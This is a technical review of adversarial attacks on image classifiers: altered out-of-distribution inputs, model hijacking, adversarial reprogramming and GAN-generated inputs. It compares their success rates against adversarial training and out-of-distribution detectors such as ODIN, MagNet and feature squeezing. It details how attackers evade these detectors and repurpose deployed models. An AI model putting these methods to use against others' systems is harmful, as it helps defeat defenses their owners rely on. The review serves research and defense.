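| | Classic adversarial example | Altered OOD input | Hijacking input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting picture | In-distribution, correctly classified | OOD | OOD, from the attacker's task |
| Correct label among the model's classes | Yes | No | No, but the attacker's task has a correct answer |
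| Purpose of the perturbation | Replace the correct label | Produce a chosen label or chosen features | Make the output reveal the answer to the attacker's task |
| Why the size may matter | The correct label must still apply | The picture must stay foreign | The original picture must still influence the output |
| Need for invisibility | Usually assumed | Only if a person looks | Only if a person looks |
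| Measure of success | Share of pictures with a wrong or chosen label | Share with the chosen label, distance between features, or a detector's AUROC | Accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Protection from adversarial training | Substantial, up to the budget used in training | Partial, sometimes almost none | Not tested for HijackFL |

Both kinds of attack usually limit the perturbation, but for different reasons. In a classic attack without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. An X-ray given to a classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label to preserve, so the limit only has to keep the image unlike the training data. Liang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has much more freedom with OOD inputs, since even noise can be used if it doesn't resemble the training data.

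Any label a classifier gives an out-of-distribution (OOD) image is wrong, so Sehwag and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the image receives a label chosen in advance. Attackers can't rely on getting that label without altering the image. When the researchers gave unaltered images of digits to a CIFAR-10 network, its mean confidence was 0.62 for one class and 0.00 for another. After the attack, it was at least 0.99 for whichever class they chose.

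### The same search from another starting picture

The claim of Liang and colleagues combines two separate choices, the starting picture and the goal of the search, and researchers have tried all four combinations. Szegedy and colleagues started from in-distribution pictures and aimed for a label. Sabour and colleagues also started from in-distribution pictures but aimed to match another picture's features. Sehwag and colleagues started from out-of-distribution pictures and aimed for a label, while Liang and colleagues started from out-of-distribution pictures and aimed to match features. Feature matching is therefore not limited to out-of-distribution pictures.

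The optimiser is also the same. Both Sehwag and colleagues and Liang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used for classic adversarial examples. Sehwag and colleagues point out that any method for making classic adversarial examples also works when it starts from an OOD image. An attacker can therefore run the same program on a different image.

Both attacks also exploit how strongly the features respond to small pixel changes. A defense against one should therefore also help against the other. Adversarial training is the obvious defense to test.

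### How far adversarial training helps

Sehwag and colleagues used 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, they took OOD images from five sources: the other two training sets, the VOC12 photo collection, 10,000 photographs from the internet and 10,000 images of random noise. They usually picked the target label at random from the classes the network had not already predicted.

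On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the success rate quickly reached 100% for both in-distribution and OOD starting pictures. The starting picture made a difference once the network had a defense. The table gives the share of pictures that received the chosen label on four defended networks.

| Starting pictures | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | MNIST, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, provable defense | MNIST, provable defense |
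|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 22.9% | 1.5% | 15.1% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 97.2% | 23.4% | 72.1% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 99.3% | 26.4% | 68.7% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 95.4% | 19.8% | 58.4% |
| Noise | 87.9% | 100% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | – | 3.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | – | 97.6% | – | 67.2% |

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, where pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.3 for the adversarially trained network and 0.1 for the provable defense.

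Sehwag and colleagues summarise these results by saying that attacks succeed up to four times as often with OOD images as with in-distribution ones. That figure comes from the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the success rate was 22.9% with in-distribution images and 87.9% with noise. On the MNIST network the ratio is above 60, partly because the in-distribution rate is close to zero.

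OOD pictures are not always the better starting point. Digits did worse than in-distribution pictures on both CIFAR-10 networks, and Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the digits' distinctive structure is the reason. The advantage of OOD pictures also nearly disappeared on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network when the attack aimed for the class with the lowest initial probability. The success rate was 5.1% from in-distribution pictures and between 0% and 12.2% from OOD pictures. On the MNIST network, attacks with this harder goal still succeeded at least 92% of the time from OOD pictures, compared with 0% from MNIST digits.

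The provable defense computes an upper bound on how much any perturbation within the budget can harm the classification of a given picture, and training keeps this bound low. The high success rates from OOD pictures on MNIST don't contradict the bound, because the bound covers only the pictures it is computed for and perturbations of them within the budget. The CIFAR-10 version is a weaker test because its training used a budget of 2 levels while the attack used 8, and the network classified only 66.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Training with a budget of 8 would have cut this accuracy to 27.1%.

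For ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing, a defense that trains a network to give similar class scores to a picture and its altered version. The defense failed for every type of starting picture, with attacks succeeding 99.4% of the time from ImageNet pictures, at least 98.8% from digits and other photographs, but only 48.5% from noise.

These results partly contradict the claim that the attacks are completely different. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 roughly halved the success of attacks that used ImageNet, VOC12 and internet photographs, even though the training included no pictures from those sources. The training must therefore have reduced a weakness that both kinds of attack exploit. But it protected in-distribution pictures much better, and on MNIST it barely helped against OOD pictures.

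### Why the protection weakens away from the training data

Adversarial training minimises a weighted sum of two losses for every training picture $x$ with correct label $y$:

$$w\,\ell(x, y) + (1 - w)\,\ell(\tilde{x}, y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{x}$ is the picture after an attack within the budget. Both terms require a labeled training picture, so the training objective places no constraint on how the network responds to an X-ray or to inputs near it.

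With a budget of 8 levels, each CIFAR-10 training picture is at the centre of a box that allows at most 17 values for each of the picture's 3,072 numbers. One box therefore contains at most $(17/256)^{3072}$, or about $10^{-3618}$, of all possible pictures. The boxes around all 50,000 training pictures together contain less than $10^{-3613}$ of all possible pictures.

This number overstates the gap. A new photograph of a truck also lies outside all the boxes, because some of its pixels will differ from those of every training picture by more than 8 levels. Yet adversarial training protects new photographs of trucks fairly well. Sehwag and colleagues explain that training and test pictures come from the same distribution, so what the network learns about one set carries over to the other. OOD pictures come from a different distribution, so the protection isn't guaranteed to extend to them.

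A perturbation may also have less evidence to overcome when it starts from noise, which contains little evidence for any class, than when it starts from a photograph of a truck, which contains strong evidence for "truck". The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.93 on its own test pictures, about 0.74 on the three sets of foreign photographs and 0.52 on noise. Attacks succeeded least often on the test pictures, more often on the foreign photographs and most often on noise.

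This can't be the whole explanation. The same network had a mean confidence of 0.81 on digits, but digits were much harder to alter than CIFAR-10 pictures. The MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.92 on unaltered noise, and the attack still succeeded every time. Comparing OOD and in-distribution pictures with equal starting confidence would help separate the two explanations, but Sehwag and colleagues did not do this.

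### Adding foreign pictures to the training

Adversarial training covers only the images it uses, so one option is to include out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Sehwag and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network an extra "background" class and trained the network to assign OOD images to it, both before and after an attack. They added 5,000 images from one OOD source, as many as CIFAR-10 has for each of its classes. In another test, they combined four sources, each with its own background class.

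The table shows how often altered OOD pictures still received the chosen CIFAR-10 label, with a budget of 8 levels.

| Pictures added to the training | Attack from ImageNet | Attack from VOC12 | Attack from internet photographs | Attack from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST digits | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
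| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| All four | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

Training on the 5,000 ImageNet pictures, less than half a percent of that collection, also stopped attacks that started from noise, even though the training included no noise. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell only slightly, by at most 1% with one added source and by 3.1% with all four. Attacks that started from in-distribution pictures succeeded about as often as before.

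How well the protection generalises depends heavily on the added pictures. Adding digits helped against digits and, to some extent, noise, but did little against anything else. Adding internet photographs almost stopped attacks using other internet photographs but hardly affected those using ImageNet or VOC12. The network may have learned to recognise something specific to the internet collection, such as a trace of how the researchers resized the pictures, rather than what foreign photographs have in common.

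The protection also depends on the budget. When training included all four sources and the budget was 16 levels, the success rate was back at 49.0% for inputs starting from ImageNet, 80.2% from VOC12, 43.7% from internet photographs and 51.4% from noise.

Liang and colleagues reject this kind of remedy in principle. They argue that adversarial training is feasible because the slightly altered versions of training pictures form a small set, whereas the set of OOD pictures is too vast for anyone to collect and label enough of them. But a vast set doesn't rule out training. The set of possible truck photographs is also vast, yet a few thousand examples are enough to recognise most new ones. The remedy depends on whether the network learns a general rule for rejecting OOD pictures. The results of Sehwag and colleagues show some generalisation but no general rule, so an attacker can pick whichever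 source the training left out. They describe robustness against all OOD inputs as the main unsolved problem.

The claim that the two attacks are completely different is therefore only partly true. They differ in what counts as an error and partly in how to defend against them. Classic adversarial training teaches the network to give an altered image its correct label, while a defense against out-of-distribution images has to teach the network to reject them. Both attacks affect an undefended network in much the same way.

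### Detectors that were built for one kind of input

A network doesn't have to resist the attack if a detector rejects the altered picture. Sehwag and colleagues tested two OOD detectors on CIFAR-10 networks, each set to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures. One, ODIN, divides the class scores by a large constant and slightly alters each picture before it checks the confidence. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, is trained to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes for synthetic unfamiliar pictures.

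The detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered OOD pictures. The table shows what share of altered ones they missed.

| Starting pictures | ODIN, budget 8 | ODIN, budget 16 | Calibrated classifier, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Noise | 0% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

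The attack only raised the network's confidence in the chosen label and did not target the detectors, but it often fooled them because both rely on confidence. The worst result, 99.8%, was for ODIN on digits with the larger budget. The low figures for noise depend on the network used, a DenseNet. On a wide residual network, ODIN missed nearly all of the altered noise.

The calibrated classifier missed fewer than half of the altered pictures, but it may not be truly resistant to the attack. The attack fell far short of complete success even with no limit on the perturbation, when an attacker could simply submit a CIFAR-10 picture. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this classifier gives the search uninformative gradients. An attack that doesn't depend on those gradients might do better.

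Other detectors, such as feature squeezing, target adversarial examples instead of OOD inputs. Feature squeezing simplifies the picture, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels, and flags the input if the network's output changes too much. Sehwag and colleagues accounted for this step in their search and reached 100% success on CIFAR-10 from every starting source. In the cases they compared, OOD pictures needed smaller changes than in-distribution ones. On an MNIST network, the mean $L_2$ change was 2.12 from CIFAR-10 pictures and 5.67 from digits.

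Li and colleagues tested feature squeezing as a defense against HijackFL. For digits on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a strict threshold reduced the attack's success from 92.75% to 12.23%, but accuracy on the deployed task fell from 88.03% to 57.36%. A lenient threshold kept accuracy at 86.41% but left the attack's success at 89.34%. This was an easy test for the defense because the cloaks had not been prepared to evade the detector.

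MagNet, another detector of adversarial examples, can reject a picture that differs too much from an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so it partly tests Liang and colleagues' prediction that reconstruction would expose their attack. The prediction held on MNIST. Even with a search designed to reduce the reconstruction error, altered OOD pictures got past MagNet and received the chosen label at most 1.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for altered digits. The OOD pictures' reconstruction error was typically about ten times the threshold. Darkening them first, to imitate MNIST's black background, raised success to as much as 12%.

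On CIFAR-10, however, MagNet stopped few attacks. Attacks that started from noise or from photographs outside CIFAR-10 succeeded 92.5% to 97.3% of the time, slightly more often than those that started from CIFAR-10 pictures (90.1%). Only attacks that started from digits usually failed, with a success rate of 18.0%. An autoencoder trained on varied photographs can probably reconstruct other photographs quite well, whereas one trained on digits may reconstruct them very poorly.

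### Finding a foreign picture that needs no perturbation

The attacks so far start from a fixed picture and alter its pixels. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, let a picture generator supply the foreign picture instead. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into a picture. Their search looks for a code whose picture the target model $F$ assigns to the chosen class $t$:

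$$z' = \arg\min_z \; \ell\big(F(G(z)),\, t\big)$$

The search changes the generator's input code while the generator and the model stay fixed. The generator produces the image directly, so there is no original image to measure a perturbation against.

Hu and Pang trained one generator on human faces and another on cartoon faces, then attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Their search used gradients when they had full access to the target model. When they could only query the model, they used its outputs alone, with up to 25,000 queries per picture.

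| Deployed task | Full access | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 83–97% |
| Traffic signs | 97–100% | 62–92% |

The ranges cover two network architectures and both kinds of face. Averages also hide large differences between classes. The query-only attacks on one traffic-sign network reached the hardest class in one of ten attempts. The search stopped as soon as the chosen class had the highest probability, so a success on these undefended models doesn't imply high confidence.

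Hu and Pang report that their method matches or beats eight perturbation attacks that start from face pictures. With full access, three of the eight also reached 100% on CIFAR-10. With queries only, the new method reached about 90% on traffic signs, compared with 27% or less for the perturbation attacks. But the perturbation attacks could change each pixel by only 8 levels, while the new method's generator could produce any picture. Some of the competing query methods also had less information because they use only the predicted label. The results show that the method works, but not that it is more efficient under equal conditions.

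They then added OOD detectors and counted a success only if the picture passed the detector and received the chosen label. They tested ODIN, Outlier Exposure and ATOM. The last two train partly on pictures from an additional OOD dataset, and ATOM selects the most informative of these pictures and also uses adversarial training.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, queries only | Traffic signs, full access | Traffic signs, queries only |
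|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 86–96% | 40–59% | 69–94% | 10–37% |
| Outlier Exposure | 13–56% | 35–75% | 23–73% | 1–7% |
| ATOM | 56–86% | 11–34% | 55–63% | 0.2–3% |

Against Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, the attack sometimes did better with queries than with full access. An attacker with full access can always run the query attack too, so the low full-access figures reflect a poor search more than a strong detector. Hu and Pang confirmed that the search matters by replacing its optimiser with Adam in one setting, which raised success from 27% to 49% against Outlier Exposure and from 86% to 99% against ATOM.

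The detectors helped most against query-only attacks on traffic signs. They also did much better on ordinary OOD pictures, of which Outlier Exposure and ATOM accepted less than 0.3%, although ODIN accepted about half of them on CIFAR-10. Hu and Pang also tested a generator of church pictures because the detectors' developers had used such pictures. With this generator, full-access attacks on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded 81% of the time against ODIN, 27% against Outlier Exposure and 50% against ATOM.

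These figures come from only ten pictures per class, so each CIFAR-10 average covers 100 pictures. All pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and the experiments used one type of GAN. The objective does not require the result to remain a convincing face. Hu and Pang suggest training detectors on GAN pictures as a possible defense, but they did not test it.

The paper describes its method as fundamentally different from perturbation attacks. The method does show that an out-of-distribution image can receive a chosen label without an added perturbation. Like those attacks, though, it searches by following the target model's response towards a chosen class, and only the quantity it adjusts is new. It is also unsuitable for hijacking, because it creates an image to fit an answer chosen in advance.

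### How small the change has to be

Many experiments use a budget of 8 of 255 levels, which is hard for people to notice. HijackFL goes far beyond this. Its cloaked picture is $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,\delta$, so the change to each pixel is

$$(1 - \alpha)(\delta - x)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a black pixel under a white part of the cloak changes by 127.5 levels, about 16 times the common budget of 8. A pixel with brightness 100 can end anywhere from 50 to 177.5, compared with 92 to 108 under that budget. In the $L_2$ norm, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the largest possible change to a 32-by-32-pixel picture is $0.5\sqrt{3072} \approx 27.7$. A budget of 8 levels allows 1.7, and Liang and colleagues allowed 10 in their traffic-sign test.

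Li and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In most settings, success peaked between 0.5 and 0.7. Even at 0.7, a pixel can move by up to 76.5 levels.

Under this formula, neither extreme can work. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing remains of the digit, so every image produces the same responses. At $\alpha = 1$ there is no cloak, so the attacker gets only the labels that the model gives to unaltered digits. Between these extremes, a larger $\alpha$ preserves more of the contrast that distinguishes a 1 from a 7, but gives the cloak less room to move the features. The best range balances these two needs, neither of which involves hiding the cloak.

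A perturbation that looks small to a person may be large for the network. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Sehwag and colleagues, attacks starting from in-distribution pictures succeeded 1.3% of the time with a budget of 1 level, 22.9% with 8 and 65.6% with 16. Attacks starting from ImageNet pictures succeeded 3.2%, 44.9% and 83.8% of the time at the same budgets. The network was trained with a budget of 8, and a change of 16 is still fairly subtle to the eye. The attacks from ImageNet pictures succeeded about 2.5 times as often as the others at the smallest budget but only 1.3 times as often at the largest, so a comparison between the two kinds of attack needs to state the budget.

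Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons to limit how much an attacker changes an out-of-distribution picture. First, a limit shows how close a successful picture can be to an ordinary out-of-distribution one. Second, the attacker may need to preserve what the picture shows. They got Clarifai's content-moderation service to label 30 harmless pictures of digits, clothing and noise as objectionable, with a mean confidence of 0.7. A human moderator should still find nothing objectionable in such pictures, because otherwise the label would be correct.

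Their tests with traffic signs include attacks with and without this constraint. They altered some logos so slightly that the changes were hard to see, and they also designed custom signs with no limit on the change inside a fixed outline. The search for both kinds of image included random changes in lighting, angle and size. They then printed the images and showed them to a sign-recognition system, which gave the custom signs the chosen label in 95.2% of cases. This result partly answers the doubt about Liang and colleagues' traffic-sign test, which set pixel values directly, because it shows that a physical attack is possible if the search allows for road conditions.

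A hijacker who sends cloaked digits to an online animal classifier does not need to hide the cloaks if only software processes the queries. To a person checking the inputs, a digit without a cloak would look just as out of place. Visibility matters only if someone inspects the pictures or a program compares them with ordinary inputs, which is why Li and colleagues regard the visible difference as a limitation. They suggest that the search could also keep the cloaked picture close to an ordinary training picture in its pixels, but they expect this requirement to make the cloaks less effective.

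## Other ways to run a foreign task on someone else's model

HijackFL moves every cloaked digit toward an anchor in the target model's feature space. Other attacks have made models perform foreign tasks without trying to align features, and their results help show whether hijacking requires alignment.

### One pattern around every input

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made ImageNet classifiers count squares. They placed each 36 by 36 pixel picture, containing one to ten white squares, at the centre of a 299 by 299 pixel coloured pattern and read the count from the predicted label. The label "tench" meant one square, "goldfish" meant two, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten. The pattern, which they call an adversarial program, was the same for every picture, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

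If $\tilde{X}$ is the small picture padded to full size, the model receives

$$X_{adv} = \tilde{X} + \tanh(W \odot M)$$

The attacker trains the numbers in $W$. The mask $M$ is 0 where the small picture sits and 1 everywhere else, and the tanh function keeps the pattern between −1 and 1, the valid range of pixel values for these networks. With $h(y)$ as the ImageNet label that stands for the answer $y$, training minimises

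$$-\log P\big(h(y) \mid X_{adv}\big) + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

over labeled examples of the attacker's task. The second term keeps $W$ small to reduce overfitting. Unlike the loss of HijackFL, this one contains no feature vectors. One program also serves all the answers, so, unlike in HijackFL, the attacker needs a single query per picture and only the top label.

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six networks to count squares, read MNIST digits and classify CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows accuracy on pictures they hadn't used to train the program.

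| Network | Squares | Digits | Digits with shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 | Digits, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
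| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

In the test with shuffled pixels, accuracy stayed about the same and rose on four of the six networks, although shuffling destroys the shapes. This suggests that the networks' success doesn't depend on features they had already learned to recognise that digits and photographs share, such as edges and curves.

Training still seemed to matter, because five of the six networks did poorly with random weights. The accuracies of two of these five match the shares of 1s and 2s in MNIST's test set, so each probably gave the same answer for every digit, as in HijackFL's test with a single cloak.

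Adversarial training did not prevent reprogramming. An adversarially trained Inception V3 classified digits with 97.52% accuracy once reprogrammed, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial program can be far larger than the perturbations used in such training, and that protection learned on the original data may not extend to foreign data. The attack also worked, with lower accuracy, when they shrank the program, made it nearly invisible, or hid both the program and a shuffled digit inside an ordinary photograph.

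### Why the model must be nonlinear

Reprogramming can't work on a linear model because the program adds the same constant to the output for every picture. For the same reason, a cloak can't help a linear feature extractor tell two digits apart.

ReLU units remove the limitation, because a constant can switch them off. Take an invented network with two units whose output is

$$\max(0,\, s + b_1) - \max(0,\, s + b_2)$$

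Here $s$ is a signal from the digit, between 0 and 10, and the program sets $b_1$ and $b_2$. With both at zero, the two units cancel and the output is zero for every digit. If the program sets $b_2$ to −10, the second unit stays off and the output equals $s$, so a constant input has made the network respond to differences between digits that it previously ignored.

### Text, sound and access by query

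Attackers can also reprogram a model for other kinds of data. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) lists cases in which researchers reprogrammed text classifiers, or used ImageNet networks to classify DNA sequences and to recognise the sentiment or topic of a text. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) points out that some methods of this kind train an extra layer to convert the model's outputs into the attacker's answers. That layer can do part of the classification, so these results are weaker evidence of what an input pattern can achieve alone.

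Elsayed and colleagues computed gradients from the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can instead send many inputs and use the predictions to improve the program. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reports that earlier researchers succeeded with this method. It also reports that reprogramming sometimes outperformed fine-tuning (adjusting the model's weights) when labeled data were scarce. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) suspect that reprogramming has this advantage because a program usually has far fewer adjustable numbers than a network, so a small dataset is enough to train the program.

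### Whether the examples pull in the same direction

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know why reprogramming sometimes fails. They had tried and failed to reprogram a small network for handwritten Chinese digits to recognize Arabic digits, though this had seemed easier than reprogramming an ImageNet network.

Their analysis replaces the loss with its linear approximation. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for example $i$ with respect to the program's pixels, and let $g$ be the average over all examples. For a program $\delta$,

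$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta^\top g$$

Every program pixel must lie between −1 and 1. The best choice sets each one to the opposite sign of its average gradient, which lowers the loss by the sum of the absolute values, $\|g\|_1$. One program has to serve all examples. If some of them need a brighter pixel and others need the same pixel darker, their gradients cancel in the average and the program gains little. The following ratio measures how much survives:

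$$r = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_1}$$

Suppose a program has two pixels and two examples have gradients $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$. Their average is $(2, 0)$, so $r = 2/3$. If the gradients are instead $(2, -1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, their average is zero, so $r = 0$.

Zheng and colleagues call $r$ gradient alignment and say that it reaches 1 whenever the gradients are orthogonal. This is true in their example, where each gradient affects a different pixel, but not in general. The gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are orthogonal, but their $r$ is 0.5. The ratio measures whether the examples' gradients have opposite signs at the same pixel, rather than the angle between them.

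They tested 14 combinations of network, deployed task and attacker's task. For each one, they fixed the label mapping in advance, trained a program on 5,000 images and measured accuracy on 1,000 others. The table shows half of the results.

| Deployed task | Attacker's task | Network | Accuracy without program | Accuracy with program | $r$ after training the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 5.3% | 98.1% | 0.21 |
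| ImageNet | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 11.6% | 90.1% | 0.19 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.3% | 46.0% | 0.11 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 12.8% | 49.1% | 0.09 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 9.9% | 21.8% | 0.05 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | CWNet (small) | 9.9% | 19.1% | 0.05 |
| None (random weights) | Arabic digits | AlexNet | 11.8% | 20.5% | 0.06 |

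Choosing a task similar to the model's original one gave the attacker no advantage. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best when the network is large, its training data is varied, and the attacker's task is simple. The same AlexNet architecture was far more useful to the attacker after training on ImageNet than after training on images of the ten digits.

Without the program, accuracy was close to guessing, even where it later reached 98% with the program, so the attacker doesn't need a model that already tends to predict the right classes. The networks put most of the padded images into one or a few classes. The researchers estimated that choosing the mapping from the prediction counts, as HijackFL does, would have helped with at most three of the ten digits.

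The ratio $r$ has a 0.98 correlation with accuracy, but only when computed after training the program. Before training, the two networks for Chinese digits had the highest values, 0.92 and 0.93, and both failed. After training, an attacker can measure the accuracy directly, and Englert and Lazić object that the correlation at that point is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it for prediction.

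The linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, but these programs use the full range of pixel values. A lower loss also doesn't imply that the model can perform the new task. For example, the formula can predict a lower loss for a linear model because a program can correct the model's bias toward certain classes, but the program can't make the model process the pictures differently.

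The formula also implies that a program with more pixels has more influence. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the frame from 224×224 to 64×64 pixels, accuracy on Arabic digits fell from 90.6% to 70.6% on EfficientNet and from 90.1% to 76.5% on AlexNet. Most of the accuracy remained even though the smaller program had about a fifteenth as many pixels.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that random networks might fail for a simple reason, such as badly scaled weights. Englert and Lazić found evidence for this in batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no such averages, so the layers use the software's default values, which leave the signals unchanged.

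Englert and Lazić fed 50 pictures of random noise through each untrained network, let the layers record the averages, and then kept the whole network fixed. They enlarged the digits to the size of the program and blended the two:

$$v \cdot \text{digit} + (1 - v) \cdot \text{program}$$

With $v$ around 0.046, which leaves the digit faintly visible, the random networks reached these accuracies on MNIST, averaged over five sets of random weights:

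| Network with random weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1% |
| ResNet-101V2 | 90.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 88.8% |
| ResNet-152V2 | 72.0% |

Most of these figures are only a few points below those Elsayed and colleagues reported for trained networks. Training on ImageNet therefore helps but isn't necessary for reading digits. The experiments cover MNIST and two similar datasets, and accuracy on those two was lower in several cases. None of the three is as hard as CIFAR-10, where the knowledge in trained weights may matter more.

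The result is also relevant to feature alignment, because a random network has not been trained and so has no in-distribution features for the digits to match. The program only has to make the network give different digits different labels.

HijackFL blends its images by the same formula, but in most settings it did best with at least half of the weight on the digit, compared with less than 5% here. It also uses far less optimisation, training each cloak for 100 steps, whereas Englert and Lazić trained each program for 24,000.

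### How a program can select neurons

Englert and Lazić also proved that reprogramming works on random networks in a simplified setting. The network has one layer of $k$ ReLU neurons with random weights $w_j$ and adds up their outputs with random weights $a_j$:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\, w_j^\top x)$$

The attacker's task has two classes, represented by a pattern $\phi$ and its opposite $-\phi$. The pattern's coordinates differ only in sign, somewhat like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Each example is a scaled copy of its class's pattern in which every coordinate flips its sign with probability slightly below one half. The attacker wants a positive output for the first class and a negative one for the second.

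A neuron helps with this task if $a_j (w_j^\top \phi)$ is positive. If both factors are positive, the neuron responds to the pattern $\phi$ and pushes the output up, which is correct for the first class. If both are negative, it responds to $-\phi$ and pushes the output down, which is correct for the second class. If the factors have opposite signs, the neuron pushes the output the wrong way.

The program $p$ suppresses the unhelpful neurons. Englert and Lazić choose it so that

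$$w_j^\top p = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for helpful neurons} \\ -\sqrt{d/u} & \text{for unhelpful neurons} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $u$ is the number of unhelpful neurons. A solution almost certainly exists if the network has no more neurons than inputs, because the random weight vectors are then linearly independent. For large enough $d$, the expected accuracy can come arbitrarily close to 100%, provided that the number of neurons, the scale of the patterns and the difficulty of the task don't grow too fast. The program acts like the constant that switched off a unit in the invented network, but on many neurons at once.

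A second theorem shows that training can prevent this. It assumes that any two training examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions, while examples of different classes are perpendicular or point away from each other. With enough training, every neuron ends up at zero or points in one of two directions, one for each class of the deployed task, so the program has little variety to select from.

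For some tasks the reprogrammed network then does hardly better than guessing, whatever the program. If $\tau$ is the amount by which the flipping probability falls short of one half, and $c$ is the cosine between $\phi$ and the difference of the two learned directions, the accuracy is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, e^{-2 d \tau^2 c^2}$$

The bound holds when the label mapping and the learned direction point opposite ways. With 784 inputs, $\tau = 0.1$ and $c = -0.5$, it limits accuracy to 51%. But two unrelated directions in so many dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.036, for which the limit is 99%. An attacker who knows the task could also avoid the bound by swapping the two labels. The theorem therefore proves that training can obstruct reprogramming, but mainly for tasks that conflict with what the network has learned. Englert and Lazić leave for future work whether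 long training has this effect in practice.

### A bound that does involve alignment

In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) reprogrammed speech-recognition models to classify other kinds of time series, with competitive results on around two thirds of 30 tasks. They also proved an upper bound on the error.

According to the summary of the theorem in *Model Reprogramming* (2022), the expected error on the attacker's task is at most the model's error on the deployed task plus a second term. That term depends on the Wasserstein distance between the model's internal representations of the reprogrammed inputs and those of the deployed task's data. This distance is the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.

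This theorem supports feature alignment as a strategy. If a model is accurate and the program moves the foreign inputs to where the model's usual data lie, the model must also do well on the new task. The theorem assumes, among other things about the labels, a one-to-one mapping between classes. Without such assumptions, the two sets of features could coincide while the model misclassified every digit.

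However, an upper limit on error doesn't show that alignment is necessary. An untrained ImageNet network misclassifies nearly every photograph, so the first quantity alone raises the limit enough to allow almost any error on the new task. Yet Englert and Lazić's random networks still classify about nine in ten digits correctly.

### Comparing responses instead of changing inputs

SnatchML, the attack of Ghorbel and colleagues, leaves both the model and the inputs unaltered. The attacker needs at least one labeled example $x_i$ for each class of the attacker's task. The attacker sends these examples to the target model and stores its responses $\zeta(x_i)$, which can be the class scores or, with access to the model's internals, feature vectors. A new input $x$ then receives the label of the example with the most similar response:

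$$\text{label}(x) = \ell_p, \qquad p = \arg\min_i \, D\big(\zeta(x_i),\, \zeta(x)\big)$$

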